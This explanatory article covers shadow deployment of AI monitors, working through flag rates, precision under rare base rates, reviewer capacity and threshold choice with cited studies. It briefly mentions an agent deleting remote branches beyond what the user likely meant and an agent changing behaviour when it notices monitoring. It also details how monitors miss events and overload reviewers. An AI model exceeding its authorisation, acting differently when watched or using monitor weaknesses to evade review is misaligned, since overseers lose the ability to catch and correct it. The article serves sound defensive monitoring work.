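# Shadow deployment of AI monitors and measuring alert volume before launch

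## What shadow deployment of a monitor is

An AI monitor is a program, often an AI model, that checks the inputs, outputs or actions of an AI system and flags any that appear harmful or suspicious. In a shadow deployment, the monitor's owners run it on live data and record its flags, but don't show them to operators or act on them. This lets the owners estimate how many alerts the monitor would raise, and how many would be correct, before anyone has to respond to them.

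*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) gives a small example of why shadow deployment is useful. Wu, an independent researcher, runs a system of AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with software tools) that produces digests and analyses for its users. The system occasionally turned an internal error into fluent, false text, such as a report of a "platform crisis" pieced together from captured error pages. Wu built a monitor for such failures and tested it on past incidents, where it caught all six known failures and raised no false alarms on four other cases. Wu then ran it in shadow on live output. The first run produced a systematic false positive, which Wu fixed before any flag could page anyone.

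That is one person's account of their own system, so it can't be used to estimate how often a monitor with a clean test score has a problem. But the same arithmetic applies to other systems. Suppose a larger service handles 100,000 events a day, nearly all of them harmless. A monitor that wrongly flags one harmless event in 10,000 would raise about ten false alerts a day, and one that wrongly flags one in ten would raise about ten thousand. A test with four harmless examples can hardly distinguish the two, because the worse monitor would have about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of passing all four.

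Larger test sets narrow the range, but the people who assemble them usually choose hard cases. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI warns that it picked its test conversations for their difficulty and that error rates on them do not represent average traffic. To find out the daily number of alerts, the monitor's owner has to run it on real traffic.

### One event, from score to label

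Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a useful example involving Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (a branch is a parallel version of a code base). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, matched them against a pattern and issued a command to delete the matches. The user may have meant only the local copies.

A monitor running in shadow on that agent would read the delete command (the event), perhaps along with the user's messages, and return a score, say 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the owners have set a threshold of 0.70, the event counts as flagged. The safety checks in *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*, from Amazon's cloud service AWS, also return a number between 0 and 1, and the customer decides what to do with it. Other monitors return only a yes or no. Anthropic's classifier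 for Claude Code starts with a filter of this kind, and its instruction to "err on the side of blocking" has the same effect as a low threshold.

A live monitor would now act on the command, but in shadow the program only writes a line to a log and the deletion goes ahead. ezrules' *Shadow Deployment*, the documentation of a rule engine for screening transactions, describes how this works. The engine evaluates every incoming event twice. The production rules return their result to the caller as usual, while the candidate rule's result goes only to a separate log. If the shadow evaluation crashes, the engine suppresses the error to protect the main path, so that event may have no shadow record. The documentation therefore advises comparing the number of shadow results with the total number of events. Without this check, an owner can mistake a broken monitor for one that found nothing to flag.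 Wu had a similar problem when the monitor was at one stage connected in live mode in a way that silently did nothing.

The log has to contain enough information for someone to judge the event later. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a defence system for AI agents that records the decision, the agent's identifier, the policy version, the delay and the final outcome for every interaction, but keeps raw prompts and responses out of its routine metrics. Whoever labels the events then needs another way to get the text. Storing the score as well as the flag also lets the owners work out how many flags a different threshold would have produced.

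Labelling is the last step, and people often skip it. A person or a more careful model reads the event and decides whether it was the kind the monitor is meant to catch. Sometimes a later outcome provides the label instead. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model that Great Ormond Street Hospital in London ran on 1,052 admissions over the first six months of 2024 to predict how long each child would stay. The hospital stored the predictions where clinicians could not see them and scored them against the actual stays. The deleted branches have no such outcome, so a person has to work out what the user meant.

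### What changes at launch

Wu's monitor has two modes, shadow and on. In shadow, its verdicts appear in a separate section of a daily report and affect nothing else. When Wu turns it on, the same verdicts feed the scores and pages that a human has to deal with. An alert is a flag that reaches a person who is expected to respond.

Many AI monitors act on a flag without asking a human. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists three filter settings: block the content, mask the sensitive parts, or only report what the filter found. In Claude Code's auto mode, now the default on several paid plans according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a flag blocks the command. The agent receives the refusal with an instruction to find a safer path, and auto mode alerts a human only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.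 If no human is attached, the program stops at that point. Anthropic argues that this design makes false positives tolerable because each one usually causes a single retry instead of ending the session.

So there can be far fewer alerts than flags. The events also change when the monitor goes live. In shadow, the agent deletes the branches and moves on. If a live monitor blocks the deletion, the agent tries something else, and that attempt is a new event for the monitor to score. A flag count from a shadow deployment is a forecast of the live count, and probably a good one when the monitor's actions have little effect on later events.

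### Four counts and five rates

Suppose the owners have labelled all 100,000 events from one day of shadow deployment. Four counts then fully describe how the monitor performed at its current threshold. The numbers here are invented.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 420 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 99,480 | 99,500 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The basic terms are ratios of these counts:

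- Flag rate, the share of all events that the monitor flags: 500 / 100,000 = 0.5%.
- Base rate, the share of all events that really are harmful: 100 / 100,000 = 0.1%.
- Recall, the share of harmful events that the monitor flags: 80 / 100 = 80%. Medical papers call this sensitivity, and some AI developers report its complement, the false negative rate, here 20%.
- False positive rate, the share of harmless events that the monitor flags: 420 / 99,900 = 0.42%.
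- Precision, the share of flagged events that really are harmful: 80 / 500 = 16%.

People often confuse the false positive rate with precision. This monitor flags fewer than one in 200 harmless events, but 84% of its flags are false positives because harmful events are so rare.

Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. Anthropic's figures for auto mode show the size of this trade-off. The quick first filter alone wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless tool calls (single actions by the agent, such as running a command) and misses 6.6% of overeager ones, where the agent went beyond what the user had authorised. A slower second stage re-examines whatever the filter flags. With both stages, false positives fall to 0.4% and misses rise to 17%. The false positive rates come from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, while the miss rates come from a curated test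 set of 52 dangerous actions. Neither dataset gives a base rate, so they can't be used to calculate what share of live flags would be correct.

Precision measured on a test set carries over to production even less well, because the people who build the set choose its mix of harmful and harmless examples. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) reports that a guardrail (a monitor that can block) had a precision of 0.733 and a recall of 0.688 on deliberately tricky inputs. It cautions against treating either figure as a rate for production traffic, which its evaluation did not measure.

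### A flag rate is not a false positive rate

Without labels, a shadow log contains only the counts in the right-hand column of the table, 500 flagged and 99,500 not flagged. Of the 500 flags, 490 might be correct, or only 5. The flag rate is 0.5% in both cases, but precision is 98% in the first and 1% in the second.

Comparing two monitors does not solve this problem. In ezrules' worked example, a candidate rule holds 612 of 4,820 transactions where the production rule holds 391. That is 57% more held transactions, which matters if people have to clear them, but the comparison does not show whether the extra holds are fraud or ordinary customers. *Persona Guardrail* makes the same point about AI agents: disagreements between a shadow policy and the active one are worth examining, but they do not measure an error rate, because the active policy can also be wrong.

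A monitor's flag rate limits how high its false positive rate can be. Wrong flags cannot outnumber all flags, so the false positive rate is at most the flag rate divided by the share of events that are harmless, and that share is close to one when harmful events are rare. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a monitor for dangerous weapons-related requests in shadow on Anthropic's production traffic for a month and found a flag rate of 0.05%. They define this as the share of queries refused, which in a shadow deployment must mean queries the system would have refused. If harmful requests were rare in that traffic, the false positive rate was at most about 0.05%, so the system would have refused few harmless requests. They report no labelling of the flags, however, so the precision could be almost anything.

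A published "false positive rate" may actually be a flag rate. Anthropic reports a false positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 tool calls but does not explain how it established which calls were harmless. If it treated all of them as harmless, the 0.4% is a flag rate, and the true false positive rate would be somewhat lower.

Labelling the 500 flags would give the precision and a close estimate of the false positive rate. Recall would still be unknown, because the 20 missed events are among the 99,500 that were neither flagged nor labelled. A monitor that flags nothing has undefined precision, because the calculation is zero divided by zero. Wu's monitor raised no flags in its first 12 observed days after launch, and Wu reported its live precision as undefined instead of counting the lack of flags as a success.

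None of these rates measures how accurately reviewers judge the monitor's flags. If reviewers wrongly dismiss a quarter of the 80 correct flags, the monitor and its reviewers together catch 60 of the 100 harmful events, although the monitor's recall is still 80%. How much a monitor flags, how much it misses and how much its reviewers catch therefore need to be measured separately.

### The unit of counting

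Every rate is a rate per something, and reports are often vague about what. Say the 100,000 events in the table were tool calls, which an agent made in response to 20,000 messages in 2,000 sessions by 1,000 users. The 500 flagged calls might be spread like this:

| Unit | Total | With at least one flag | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | 100,000 | 500 | 0.5% |
| Message | 20,000 | 200 | 1% |
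| Session | 2,000 | 100 | 5% |
| User | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |

The highest of these rates is sixteen times the lowest, though all of them come from the same monitor on the same day. The gap depends on how strongly flags cluster. If the 500 flags had fallen at random across sessions of 50 calls each, they would have appeared in about 440 sessions instead of 100. The unit also affects the workload. A team has 500 alerts to read if it receives one per flagged call, or 100 longer ones if it receives one per flagged session.

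OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT show how much a rate can depend on whether it counts users or messages. OpenAI estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in around 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages. These figures estimate how common such conversations are, so they are closer to base rates than to flag rates, but the unit matters in the same way. OpenAI's figures for suicide, 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, are harder to compare because the definition changes along with the unit. The user figure counts only explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

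### Where the practice comes from

Software engineers have long tested new versions of a service on copied traffic. Gottschling's *Best practices for monitoring dark launches* describes how the operator sends a copy of production traffic to the new version but returns none of its responses to users. The concern is usually whether the service can handle the traffic. The cloud provider AWS recommends its shadow tests for models that have already passed offline validation, to check for delays and operational errors before promotion. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes shadow deployment as usually the first step in putting a model into production, before a full switch or a gradual rollout.

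Computer security arrived at a similar practice less deliberately. Vendors sold intrusion prevention systems, which block network traffic that looks like an attack, as a cure for the false positives of older detection products. TaoSecurity's *Comment on Draft NIST Publications* (2006) observed that many disappointed customers ended up running them in detect-only mode. Those customers settled on logging without blocking, and no launch followed. In April 2025, Amazon added a detect mode to its AI guardrails, which AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications* (2025) presents as a way to preview results before deployment.

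Hospitals call shadow deployment a silent trial. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, define it as integrating an AI system into the systems where staff will use it, without affecting patient care. They list uses beyond measuring accuracy, such as choosing risk thresholds, testing how the tool fits into the workflow and checking whether it is fair to local patients. They also consider silent trials under-used. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* recommends also measuring alert frequency, missing data and delay, and locking the model, so that the results apply to the version clinicians will eventually see. *The silent trial* advises that a clinic should see enough patients to gather the data within a reasonable time, which is harder when the event is rare.

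The evidence on shadow deployment and alert volume comes from several fields. AI developers have published measurements on real traffic, mostly of their own monitors. Hospitals have run silent trials in which patients' later outcomes can serve as labels. Experiments on people who review flagged events and field studies of operators examine what happens once flags become alerts, but many of these were done in settings unrelated to AI.

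## How rare events and alert load limit a monitor

Precision depends on how common harmful events are as well as on the monitor. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 sessions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would flag 90 of the harmful sessions and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Fewer than one in a hundred of those 10,089 daily flags would be correct.

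Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, gives the same answer from the rates alone:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

The numerator is the share of all sessions that are both harmful and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are harmless and flagged, so it equals the flag rate. The two shares are 0.0001 × 0.9 = 0.00009 and 0.9999 × 0.01 = 0.009999, which gives a precision of 0.9%.

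We can compare the first monitor with a second that has the same recall but a false positive rate of 0.05%, assuming a person needs five minutes to review each flag.

| | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags per day | 90 | 90 |
| False flags per day | 9,999 | 500 |
| All flags per day | 10,089 | 590 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 15% |
| Review time per day | 841 hours | 49 hours |
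| Precision on a test set that is half harmful | 99% | 99.9% |

The two monitors look almost identical on the half-and-half test set, but one creates seventeen times as much work as the other. Even with the better monitor, more than five out of six alerts are false alarms.

If the second monitor caught all 100 harmful sessions, its precision would rise only from 15% to 17%. Halving its false positive rate instead would raise precision to 26%.

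The base rate affects precision much more than the number of alerts. If only 10 sessions a day were harmful, the second monitor would still raise about 509 flags, but its precision would drop to 1.8%. A shadow deployment can therefore forecast the workload well even when nobody knows the base rate.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies Bayes' rule to programs that search computer logs for signs of an attack. The base-rate fallacy is judging what a positive result means without considering how rare the condition is. The paper's example is a small installation that produces 1,000,000 log records and suffers two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records. Treating every ten records as one event gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. A single security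 officer, who probably has other duties, responds to the alarms.

Suppose the detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000. The officer then gets about two correct alarms and one false alarm a day, a precision of about 66%. With a more realistic recall of 70%, precision is 58%. If the detector wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000, there are 100 false alarms a day, and precision is about 2% even if it catches every intrusion. Axelsson concluded that a detector's ability to suppress false alarms limits its performance more than its ability to recognise attacks does. The detector's owners should compare the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions they expect to catch, because false alarms will nearly always seem rare when compared with the number of harmless events.

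Axelsson also believed that low precision would teach the officer to ignore alarms even when there were few enough to investigate them all. The evidence for this loss of trust was thinner than the evidence about workload. Axelsson knew of no experiments on it in intrusion detection and relied on research about operators of power stations, paper mills and similar plants, which suggested that most operators would lose faith in a device even if only half its alarms were false.

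Axelsson then compared the required false positive rate of one in 100,000 with published test results. Several detectors had rates ten to a thousand times too high, while a few came close to the target. One of the tests, run for the US defence research agency DARPA, used simulated network traffic. When the testers introduced attacks the detectors had not seen before, detection fell sharply but false alarms did not increase. Axelsson suspected that false alarms stayed level because the testers had varied the attacks but not the harmless background traffic. If so, the test couldn't show how the detectors would react to unfamiliar harmless activity, which is common in live traffic.

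The calculation uses Axelsson's own estimates as inputs, and its model treats all intrusions as one kind of event of a fixed size. Axelsson also said that proving detectors could not meet the standard would take as much work as proving that they could. But the arithmetic holds for any rare event, and anyone with better inputs can redo it.

Because harmful sessions are so rare, a lack of alarms looks more reassuring than it is. In the running example, the first monitor leaves 989,911 sessions unflagged, and only ten of them are harmful, so 99.999% of the unflagged sessions are harmless. If a monitor never flagged anything, that figure would still be 99.99%. The figure is therefore almost useless for judging recall, and estimating recall on live data requires other methods.

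### Why class ratios in test sets mislead

Testing a detector on an artificial mix of harmful and harmless examples can inflate its scores. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) showed this for programs that detect Android malware. The researchers collected 129,728 apps, about 10% of them malware, close to their estimate for apps in circulation. They trained two published detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years. They then removed harmless apps from the test set until 90% of the remaining apps were malware.

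Recall stayed the same because the malware in the test had not changed, but precision rose because the detectors had fewer harmless apps to flag wrongly. The researchers combined precision and recall in the F1 score, their harmonic mean. For two detectors trained on 90% malware, changing only the test set raised F1 from 0.45 to 0.94 for one and from 0.30 to 0.96 for the other. The second detector's developers had originally reported scores of up to 0.99 on data that were 86% malware.

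Axelsson described how a reader can underestimate the number of false alarms that a correct false positive rate implies. The malware tests had a different problem, because their precision figure was wrong for real use and would have misled even a careful reader.

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) lists both problems among ten common pitfalls. Three of the *TESSERACT* researchers also worked on this paper, so the two are not fully independent. Arp and colleagues recommend reporting precision and recall for rare events, but warn that precision also misleads if the test set contains too many attacks. They reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found the base-rate fallacy fully present in 10% of them. They also surveyed the researchers who wrote those papers, and 77% of respondents agreed that the fallacy occurs frequently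 in the field.

An artificial ratio is fairly easy to correct for. Recall and the false positive rate are each calculated within one class, so the ratio doesn't affect them, and the owner can use them in Bayes' rule with a realistic base rate to estimate precision. Some recent tests of AI monitors follow this approach. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) reports the miss rate and the false alarm rate separately. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict unethical actions, recalculates precision for a base rate of 8%.

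A monitor's measured precision depends heavily on the assumed base rate. *PreAct-Bench* counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25% of unethical cases and has a precision of at least 70% at the assumed base rate. A monitor that barely passes could have a false positive rate of 2.8%. In the running example, where one session in 10,000 is harmful, that monitor would raise about 28,000 flags a day with a precision of about 0.3%.

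The correction also fails if the test examples don't resemble live ones. Arp and colleagues showed this by combining 10,000 harmless apps from Google's app store with 1,000 malicious ones. They took the malicious apps first from Chinese app stores, then from Google's. One detector's recall fell from 96% to 85%, although the ratio of harmless to malicious apps stayed the same. With the Chinese apps, the detector had partly learned to tell which store an app came from, and a reference to Google's store was among its five strongest signs that an app was harmless.

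A realistic precision figure requires a realistic class ratio, but later work found other problems that a realistic ratio doesn't fix. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compares two Android datasets that both met the earlier recommendations on class ratios and dates. All five detectors tested scored higher on one dataset than on the other, even for the same years. The datasets differed in where the apps came from and in how many antivirus programs had to flag an app before it counted as malware. An extended version of the original study, *TESSERACT* (2024), reports that performance may also vary over time even if the developers keep retraining the detector.

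Research on language models has added new pitfalls to the old ones. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) identified nine, such as test data leaking into training data, and found at least one in each of the 72 papers they reviewed. Their list, meant to complement the earlier work, does not include base rates. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still recommends reading the list by Arp and colleagues before designing an experiment.

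### Review capacity and delay

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) avoid precision and F1 because both depend on the class ratio. They fix a maximum false positive rate and compare monitors' recall within it. They argue that in deployment, the number of alerts people can review determines this maximum.

Suppose the invented service has six reviewers, each with six working hours a day for alerts. At five minutes per alert, they can clear 432 alerts a day. If 90 of those are correct, they have time for 342 false ones, so the false positive rate can be at most about 0.034%. The benchmark by Pramod and colleagues allows up to 10%, which at this service would mean about 100,000 false flags a day. Its results can show which monitors are better at that setting, but the ranking might be different at a rate three hundred times lower.

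Some monitors can't reach such a low rate at any threshold. If a monitor gives its highest score to 1% of harmless sessions, every threshold that flags anything will have a false positive rate of at least 1%. Pramod and colleagues point out that raising the threshold can't fix this because it is a limit of the monitor itself. Monitors that score events on a coarse scale, such as whole numbers from 1 to 10, seem especially likely to have this problem.

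The second monitor in the table raises 590 alerts a day, so the six reviewers leave 158 unread. If they carry these over and read the oldest first, they'll have a backlog of 1,580 after ten working days and be more than three and a half days behind. The delay will keep growing as long as the overload lasts. Changing the order of work can protect a small group of urgent cases, but it can't clear the backlog as a whole, a point that *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem* (2026) makes about teams that fix security flaws in software.

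Delays start to grow well before the team reaches capacity. For a single reviewer, a simple formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before review begins:

average wait = average review time × u / (1 − u)

Here u is utilisation, the share of working time spent on reviews. The formula assumes that alerts arrive at random and that review times follow an exponential distribution. At 50% utilisation, the average wait is five minutes, the same as the average review time. At 90%, it is 45 minutes.

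Alerts arrive unevenly, and a reviewer who has nothing to do for ten minutes can't save that time for the next busy spell. As utilisation rises, reviewers have less spare time to clear one cluster of alerts before the next arrives.

The table shows the average wait for the team of six when the system assigns each alert to a randomly chosen reviewer, and when all six take alerts from a shared queue.

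| Utilisation | Alerts per day | Wait with separate queues | Wait with a shared queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 216 | 5 minutes | 10 seconds |
| 80% | 346 | 20 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 90% | 389 | 45 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 95% | 410 | 95 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 99% | 428 | 8 hours | 81 minutes |

A shared queue is much faster because no alert waits for one busy reviewer while another is free. But it follows the same pattern, and the 18 extra alerts a day that raise utilisation from 95% to 99% make the wait more than five times as long. These are long-run averages for alerts that arrive during working hours. Alerts that arrive overnight wait until morning and add to the load at the start of the day.

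Real review times also vary, and a few very long cases can delay the rest. In the software study of 1,672 resolved issues in Apache projects, the mean time to resolution was almost eleven times the median. The backlog also rose and fell roughly with the arrival rate multiplied by the average time an issue stayed open, as Little's law predicts. That supports using queueing theory for this kind of work, although fixing software is much slower than reading alerts.

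A sensible team therefore plans for its analysts to have some spare time. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant payments, gives its standard team of six analysts enough alerts to keep them busy 80% of the time.

### What the monitor and its reviewers catch together

A harmful session can slip through in three places. The monitor may not flag it, nobody may read the alert, or the reviewer may wrongly dismiss it. The share that the whole system catches is therefore a product:

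share caught = monitor recall × share of alerts reviewed × reviewer hit rate

The reviewer hit rate is the share of correct alerts that reviewers recognise as correct when they read them. Suppose this rate is 70% for the team that receives 590 alerts a day, and that the team discards unread alerts at the end of each day. The team reads 432 of the 590 alerts, or 73%, so the system catches 0.9 × 0.73 × 0.7 = 0.46, or 46 of the 100 harmful sessions.

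Suppose the owners raise the threshold. Recall falls to 80% and the false positive rate to 0.024%, so the monitor raises 320 alerts a day, 80 of them correct. The reviewers can read them all. Suppose their hit rate also rises to 80%, because they are less rushed and a quarter of the alerts are now real. The system then catches 0.8 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the harmful sessions, or 64 a day. That is 18 more than before, even though the monitor itself flags fewer harmful sessions.

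*PixSim* assumes that analysts stop 85% of the fraudulent payments they review when a criminal has taken over an account, but only 55% when a criminal has tricked the customer into paying. According to its documentation, neither figure is calibrated, and every result about capacity depends on them. Most models of this kind also use assumed reviewer figures; measured hit rates come from separate experiments.

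*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who tires while checking 125 actions proposed by AI coding agents. Most of the actions are deliberately hard to judge. The reviewer makes no mistakes for a set number of reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. When the decline began after 25 reviews, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous actions through, while sending 64% of actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Turan notes that this result follows directly from the assumed fatigue curve. The simulation shows that more review can make a system less safe if people tire in this way, but it doesn't test whether they do.

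Even without the improved hit rate, the stricter threshold in the running example would catch more harmful sessions than the looser one (56 compared with 46 at a hit rate of 70%). With a hit rate of 80%, it would catch fewer only if raising the threshold reduced recall below about 57%.

The stricter threshold could also be the worse choice if the service hired more reviewers. Nine people could read all 590 alerts from the looser threshold. If their hit rate stayed at 70%, the system would catch 63 harmful sessions, almost the same as with the stricter threshold. At a hit rate of 80%, it would catch 72, eight more than with the stricter threshold. The choice would then depend mostly on whether catching those eight sessions is worth the cost of three more reviewers.

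The order in which people read alerts also matters, because the product above assumes that unread alerts are as likely to be correct as the ones people read. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, describes systems that rank alerts so that analysts see the most valuable ones first. If the six reviewers read the 432 highest-scoring alerts out of 590, they will read all 320 that would have passed the stricter threshold, and therefore at least 80 of the 90 correct ones. They would probably find a few more among the other 112. The looser threshold would then do at least as well as the stricter one if the extra alerts didn't lower the hit rate. If the hit rate fell from 80% to 70%, the stricter threshold would do better, even if the extra reading turned up all ten of the remaining harmful sessions.

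## Ways to measure alert volume before launch

The table lists six ways a monitor's owners can estimate its alert volume before launch, ordered from least to most like live use.

| Design | What the owners run | What it measures | What it can't show | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated test set | The monitor on labelled examples | Recall and false positive rate on those examples | Daily volume | Collecting and labelling examples |
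| Public conversations | The monitor on published chats, to set a threshold | Flag rate among other people's users | Flag rate among the owners' users | A little computing |
| Backtest | The monitor on stored past events | Volume over a past period | Recent changes and faults in the live data feed | Keeping sensitive data |
| Shadow deployment | The monitor on live events, with flags only logged | Current volume, including peaks | Reactions to the monitor | Weeks without protection |
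| Low-priority channel | The live monitor, with flags on a list that staff may read | Volume and some staff opinions | How staff handle alerts they must answer | Some staff time |
| Small launch | The live monitor, with real alerts, on a share of traffic | Reactions and review times | Very rare events and the full workload | Mistakes that affect real users |

Starting with the tests that take the least work makes sense because they can rule out bad candidates early. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on training software by trial and error, recommends a similar order for automatic controllers: offline tests, simulated stress tests, replay, shadow mode and a limited launch. Full deployment comes only after the owners have tested their monitoring and their way of switching back.

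### Tests on stored data

A curated test set can't forecast the daily number of alerts, but it quickly shows whether a new version has stopped catching something the old one caught. *Persona Guardrail* describes a system built at Uber. Its developers test each new policy on three sets: clear-cut cases, attacks and borderline cases, and examples from live traffic. A policy has to meet preset standards on all three. The developers keep the examples that prompted a change out of the sets they use to check it, and they limit how many examples can come from one source.

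Owners with no traffic yet can set a monitor's threshold using published conversations. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) does this for five monitors. The researchers took 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, after removing conversations marked as toxic. They set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of these messages. When they applied the same thresholds to another public collection, LMSYS-Chat, the monitors flagged between 2.0% and 3.6%. At those rates, an owner who expected 10,000 flags from a million messages would have received 20,000 to 36,000.

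A company's own users may differ from both collections. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) compares WildChat with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Among the least active users, creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations in WildChat but 3.5% on Copilot. A monitor that often mistakes violent fiction for real threats would therefore raise far more false alerts on WildChat than on Copilot.

Public collections are also too small to measure very low flag rates. The six reviewers in the running example can handle a false positive rate of about 0.034%. At that rate, 10,000 harmless messages would produce three or four flags, which is too few to set a threshold reliably.

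A backtest runs the monitor on its owners' past records, which avoids the problem of unfamiliar users. It can cover months of events quickly, and some outcomes may already be known, such as which payments customers later reported as fraud. PayPal backtests spending limits on its staff's use of AI models by letting administrators try a draft limit on usage the system has already recorded (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026, *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*).

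Past data may no longer resemble current traffic. ezrules' *Shipping Rule Changes with Less Guesswork* lists some typical surprises: a number arrives as text, traffic surges at a time the stored data barely cover, or a new product creates an unfamiliar pattern. AI agents add another problem. If the company has updated its agent since the data were recorded, the new version may respond to the same requests with different actions.

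Replaying data can also reveal faults in a live monitor. *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024) describes how the HKMA, Hong Kong's banking regulator, rebuilt banks' detection rules from their written specifications and compared the resulting alerts with those from the deployed rules. Most rules worked as intended. Tests like this can uncover wrongly set thresholds and mixed-up transaction codes that are hard to see on a dashboard.

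### How to run a shadow deployment

1. Fix the version and the unit of counting. The owners freeze the monitor's model, instructions and inputs for the whole run. They count in the unit that reviewers will receive, such as one alert per session. If someone changes the monitor, the count starts again. ezrules enforces this by deleting a rule's shadow results whenever someone deploys a new version of it to shadow.

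2. Choose a representative period. The run should cover several whole weeks and at least one update to the AI system. Use of AI follows people's routines. *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education* (2026) found that students' use of one assistant followed their weekly study routines, with peaks around midday and early afternoon in several subjects. Two quiet hours would be a poor guide to such a service.

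3. Keep the monitor's findings away from the monitored system. An AI agent that reads them may realise that someone is watching and change its behaviour. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a one-way channel, in which the monitor receives records of the agent's actions but never queries the agent or writes to storage that the agent can reach.

4. Log a score for every event, along with the time, the user and the reason for any flag. The owners should check that the log is complete. An early version of PayPal's system silently lost usage records when its queue was full, when a server shut down or when a user disconnected. Losses from a full queue are especially harmful here because they are likely to happen at the busiest times, so they hide the peaks.

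5. Label a sample. Uber's developers ask a stronger model to judge each sampled event without seeing the guardrail's decision. People then settle the cases where the two disagree, and also check some where they agree, since both could be wrong. Liang (2026), in *SECUREVENT*, suggests comparing flags with incident tickets too. A ticket for a harmful event that the monitor didn't flag is a known miss.

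6. Plot the number of flags per day at several thresholds, then look for the causes of any peaks.

English-language Wikipedia has a public version of this practice for its edit filters, which are volunteer-written rules that check each edit before the site saves it. A filter can log a matching edit, tag it, warn the editor or block the edit. Under the site's guideline, volunteers should run a new filter in log-only mode until they have checked a good number of matches, except in urgent cases. They can also test a draft on recent edits, which is a small backtest. Most filter logs are public, so anyone can point out harmless edits that a filter would have blocked.

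### One run, every threshold

If the owners log only flags, they learn the volume at one threshold. With the scores, they can work it out for any threshold *t*:

flags at threshold *t* = number of events with a score of at least *t*

This works because a silent flag doesn't affect later events, so the same sessions would have occurred with the same scores at any threshold.

Suppose a service with 1,000,000 sessions a day runs its monitor in shadow mode for 28 days, and its reviewers can clear 432 alerts a day.

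| Threshold | Average flags per day | Flags on the busiest day | Days with more than 432 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1,500 | 2,250 | 28 |
| 0.70 | 590 | 1,210 | 20 |
| 0.80 | 320 | 910 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 95 | 130 | 0 |

The owners can also use the reviewers' capacity to choose a threshold. The reviewers could clear 12,096 alerts over 28 days, so the owners rank all the sessions from highest to lowest score and find the one in 12,096th place. Its score is the lowest threshold at which the average volume fits. However, the team could still be overloaded on some days. A threshold of 0.80 produces a manageable average of 320 flags a day, but on its worst day the team would receive more than twice as many alerts as it could read.

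The owners should then check the threshold on days they didn't use to choose it. They could pick it from the first three weeks of scores and see whether the forecast of alert volume holds in the fourth.

Some monitors don't produce the scores needed for this method. A monitor that answers only yes or no gives a single point on the curve. In a two-stage monitor like the one in Claude Code, a slower check runs only on the events that a quick filter flags, so there are no second-stage results for the rest. To learn how a more sensitive filter would change the final alert volume, the owners have to run the slower check during the shadow deployment on the extra events that filter would flag.

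A single threshold may also be wrong for some groups of users. Banks divide their customers into segments with separate thresholds, so that a large company's normal payments don't trigger a rule meant for individuals. The HKMA found that poor segmentation had in some cases led to more false alerts, and warned that it could also leave higher risks unmonitored. A provider of AI agents could plot the scores separately for each customer or type of task.

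### Repeated causes

Suppose a customer's script caused the service's three overloaded days by repeatedly failing and restarting the same harmless session, which the monitor scored at 0.85 each time. The script caused 1,450 of the month's 8,960 flags at the 0.80 threshold, or 16%, including 600 on the busiest day. If the system merged these repeats into one alert a day, the daily average would fall from 320 to 268, and the busiest day would drop from 910 to about 310. The script would also explain why the peaks in the table disappear at the 0.90 threshold, since its sessions scored only 0.85.

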